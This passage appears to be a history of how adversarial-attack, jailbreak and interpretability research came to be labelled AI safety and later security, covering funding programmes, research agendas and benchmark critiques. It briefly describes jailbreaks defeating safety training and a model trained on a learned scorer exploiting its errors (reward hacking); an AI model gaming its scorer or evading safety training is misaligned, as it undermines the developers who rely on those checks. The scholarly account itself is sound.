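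Researchers who studied attacks called their work security and had their own funding. In October 2018 NSF awarded nearly $10 million over five years to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Penn State with Berkeley, Stanford, Wisconsin, Virginia and UC San Diego as partners. Dawn Song was one of the researchers. The center had three lines of research: defending trained models against adversarial inputs, measuring robustness, and countering the abuse of generative models (infoDOCKET, 2018). Many people would now call the last of these AI safety, but the center's money came from NSF's cybersecurity programme.

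### A stop sign on the ground

Some researchers doubted that the work on attacks had much to do with security either. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at more than fifty papers on defences. The team came from Google and Princeton and included Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of research. In nearly all the papers, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly.

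Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could exploit only by making an undetectable change, and found none. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the picture because viewers will tolerate it. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

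They also tested the best defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the limit it was designed for. When they changed the background and left the digit readable, the classifier got every image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled it, typically within six attempts. Many defences made classifiers worse at ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until one is misclassified. One defence was better than no defence only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

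Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers either to study attackers with realistic aims or to give a reason other than security for studying tiny changes to inputs. Once chatbots were released, researchers had such attackers to study, because people who write jailbreaks attack real products and can type whatever they like.

### Robustness joins the safety agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made deliberate attacks on models part of the field. Two of its four researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 agenda. The new agenda had four parts. Robustness covered rare events and deliberate attacks, and monitoring included the search for hidden behaviour inside models. Alignment dealt with giving systems the right goals, and systemic safety included using machine learning to defend computers. Most of the jailbreak research,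 the Berkeley truth probe and the hacking tests came later, but all of them fit within these four parts.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that robustness to attacks matters even when nobody is malicious. Developers cannot write down human values exactly, so a system usually learns a substitute, such as a model that scores answers. Another model trained to get high scores will then exploit the scorer's errors, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples. A scorer that is not robust can therefore cause the kind of accident that the 2016 agenda called reward hacking.

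They also asked researchers to look beyond tiny changes, since a malicious program can get past a detector without resembling a harmless one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two agendas and notes that the later one defines safety more broadly.

### Public money for safety

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, NSF invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a $20 million programme in partnership with the philanthropic funders Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

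The call opens almost exactly like Hendrycks and colleagues' abstract, describing systems that are rapidly increasing in size, acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings, in that order. Both also include the objection that developers test models "pointwise", on a fixed set of cases. Here the funder probably took its vocabulary from researchers.

The programme was open to research on interpreting a model's internal logic, but excluded "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", perhaps because NSF's cybersecurity programme already covered it. NSF's first awards gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, eight of them based wholly or partly at Princeton, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Harvard, Illinois or Berkeley. Most of the projects concern robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. Two deal with generative AI. Harvard researchers are seeking mathematical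 assurance that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and Illinois is working on ways to enforce safety constraints on what a model generates.

### Why the label changed

Researchers might have adopted the word "safety" because they became more worried about AI, because chatbots changed what they studied, because funders used the word, or because students and collaborators brought it with them.

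The best-supported explanation for the groups that study attacks is that they moved from image classifiers to language models. Fooling an image classifier produces a wrong label, so researchers talked about accuracy and robustness. A jailbreak defeats what developers call safety training. Rando and colleagues describe the shift as one to "a more holistic notion of 'safety'". Aounon Kumar and Soheil Feizi wrote about certified defences in both 2020 and 2023, but their titles changed from "certifiable robustness" for images to "certifying LLM safety". Kolter moved from "certified adversarial robustness" in 2019 to attacks on "aligned language models" in 2023. However, Bo Li's group tested the same chatbots in 2023 and kept the older word, trustworthiness.

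Funders had less influence on these groups. The first deadline for NSF's programme was 26 May 2023, too late for its awards to have prompted most of that year's jailbreak papers, and the programme excluded such work anyway. Private money probably mattered more in interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe (*Mechanistic?*, 2024) point out that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, have given millions of dollars to one branch of the field.

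Collaborators carried ideas between fields. Steinhardt and Carlini co-wrote the 2021 agenda before they worked on jailbreaks. Hendrycks went on to run the Center for AI Safety, whose researchers worked with university groups on DecodingTrust and HarmBench.

Most of the evidence about students comes from interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a training programme, MATS, that has brought in people from outside machine learning since 2021. They also mention student societies at elite universities that meet over free meals to discuss existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. A professor who wants to recruit these students has a reason to use their vocabulary.

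There is little evidence that researchers changed their minds about the danger. Steinhardt and Carlini's 2021 agenda already emphasised long-term risks, so their concern predates ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton deny that safety is a property of models and expect AI to remain a normal technology, yet they do work that counts as safety research. Kolter's role at OpenAI and Bau's campaign for access to the inside of models show concern about how companies oversee AI, but not that either man became more worried. Some researchers may have changed their opinions privately without this showing in their papers or grants.

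### Two communities in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have had a similar dispute over the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of it. The strictest covers only research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network turns its input into its output. The other three cover any study of a model's internals, anything produced by one particular community, and interpretability research in general.

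Natural language processing researchers were already analysing how neural networks process language internally in 2016. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image networks from methods that highlight the pixels behind a decision. His group turned to language models in 2021, and many newcomers followed, often because they believed that understanding models could reduce existential risk. Their methods resembled those of the language researchers, but they published on forums such as LessWrong, which many of the language researchers did not read.

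The older community complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering its results. Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found that community's main workshop, welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling activations, but said it ignored about five years of earlier work.

What counted as mechanistic could be arbitrary. Meng, Bau and colleagues used activation patching for causal tracing and presented the editing method ROME in the same paper. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello network, counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME.

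Saphra and Wiegreffe concluded that language researchers increasingly accepted the new term, partly because students and funding came with it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that the clash led to a productive exchange, but that academics have not widely adopted the word. It also describes AI safety as the shared goal of both communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history does not support that claim about the older community, which began by studying how networks represent grammar.

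### What counts as safety research

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were concerned that companies could label ordinary progress as safety progress, for example by training a larger model and advertising its higher score on a safety test. To find out which tests allow this, they collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single score for general ability, weighting the tests so that the scores differed as much as possible between models. This score accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety test.

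The correlation with general ability was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, the test of conversational ability, and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models. The general tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so the two supposed safety tests correlated with general ability about as strongly as the general tests did with each other.

Ren and colleagues included these tests because developers use them to measure alignment with human preferences. The Carnegie Mellon and Illinois groups used MT-Bench to measure usefulness, so they should expect its scores to correlate with general ability. The criticism is less damaging to jailbreak tests, since HarmBench found no relation between a model's size and its robustness within model families. Ren and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a low correlation with general ability does not show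 that a test is good.

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that the field was always broader than existential risk. They worry that a narrow definition drives away researchers who doubt predictions of catastrophe. They selected 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers from nearly 2,800 search results, and adversarial attacks and defences were one of the four main topic clusters.

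The review's method favours a broad answer. The reviewers searched for machine learning papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so a paper on robustness could qualify without mentioning AI safety, although they later removed papers that gave no safety motive. The search left out forums such as LessWrong and ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that work on these subjects was broad, but not that the researchers called it AI safety at the time.

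Rando and colleagues are more concerned about what the field gave up. The limit on changes to an image never described every real attacker, as Gilmer and colleagues complained, but it let researchers compare defences. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. Rando and his co-authors, including Carlini, who had called for broader definitions in 2021, warn that another decade of work could pass without meaningful progress.

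### From safety to security

Governments began to drop the word "safety" in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and in June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NSF has since archived the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call.

Federal interest in the subjects themselves continued. In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, were asking for ideas for AI Forge, a programme on interpretability, the control of AI systems and adversarial robustness. The research-funding website Granted reports that the programme emphasises national security and that its results are expected to be open source. AI Forge covers interpretability, as the 2023 call did, and also attacks, which that call excluded.

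The university groups do not seem to have changed their vocabulary in the same way. In 2026 Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton wrote about the reliability of agents, and Casper and colleagues, including Henderson and Kolter, wrote about managing the risks of open-weight models. Song's group at Berkeley continued to publish on cybersecurity, as it always had. Such groups need to change little to suit a government that prefers to fund security, since NSF was already funding their attack research under that heading in 2018.
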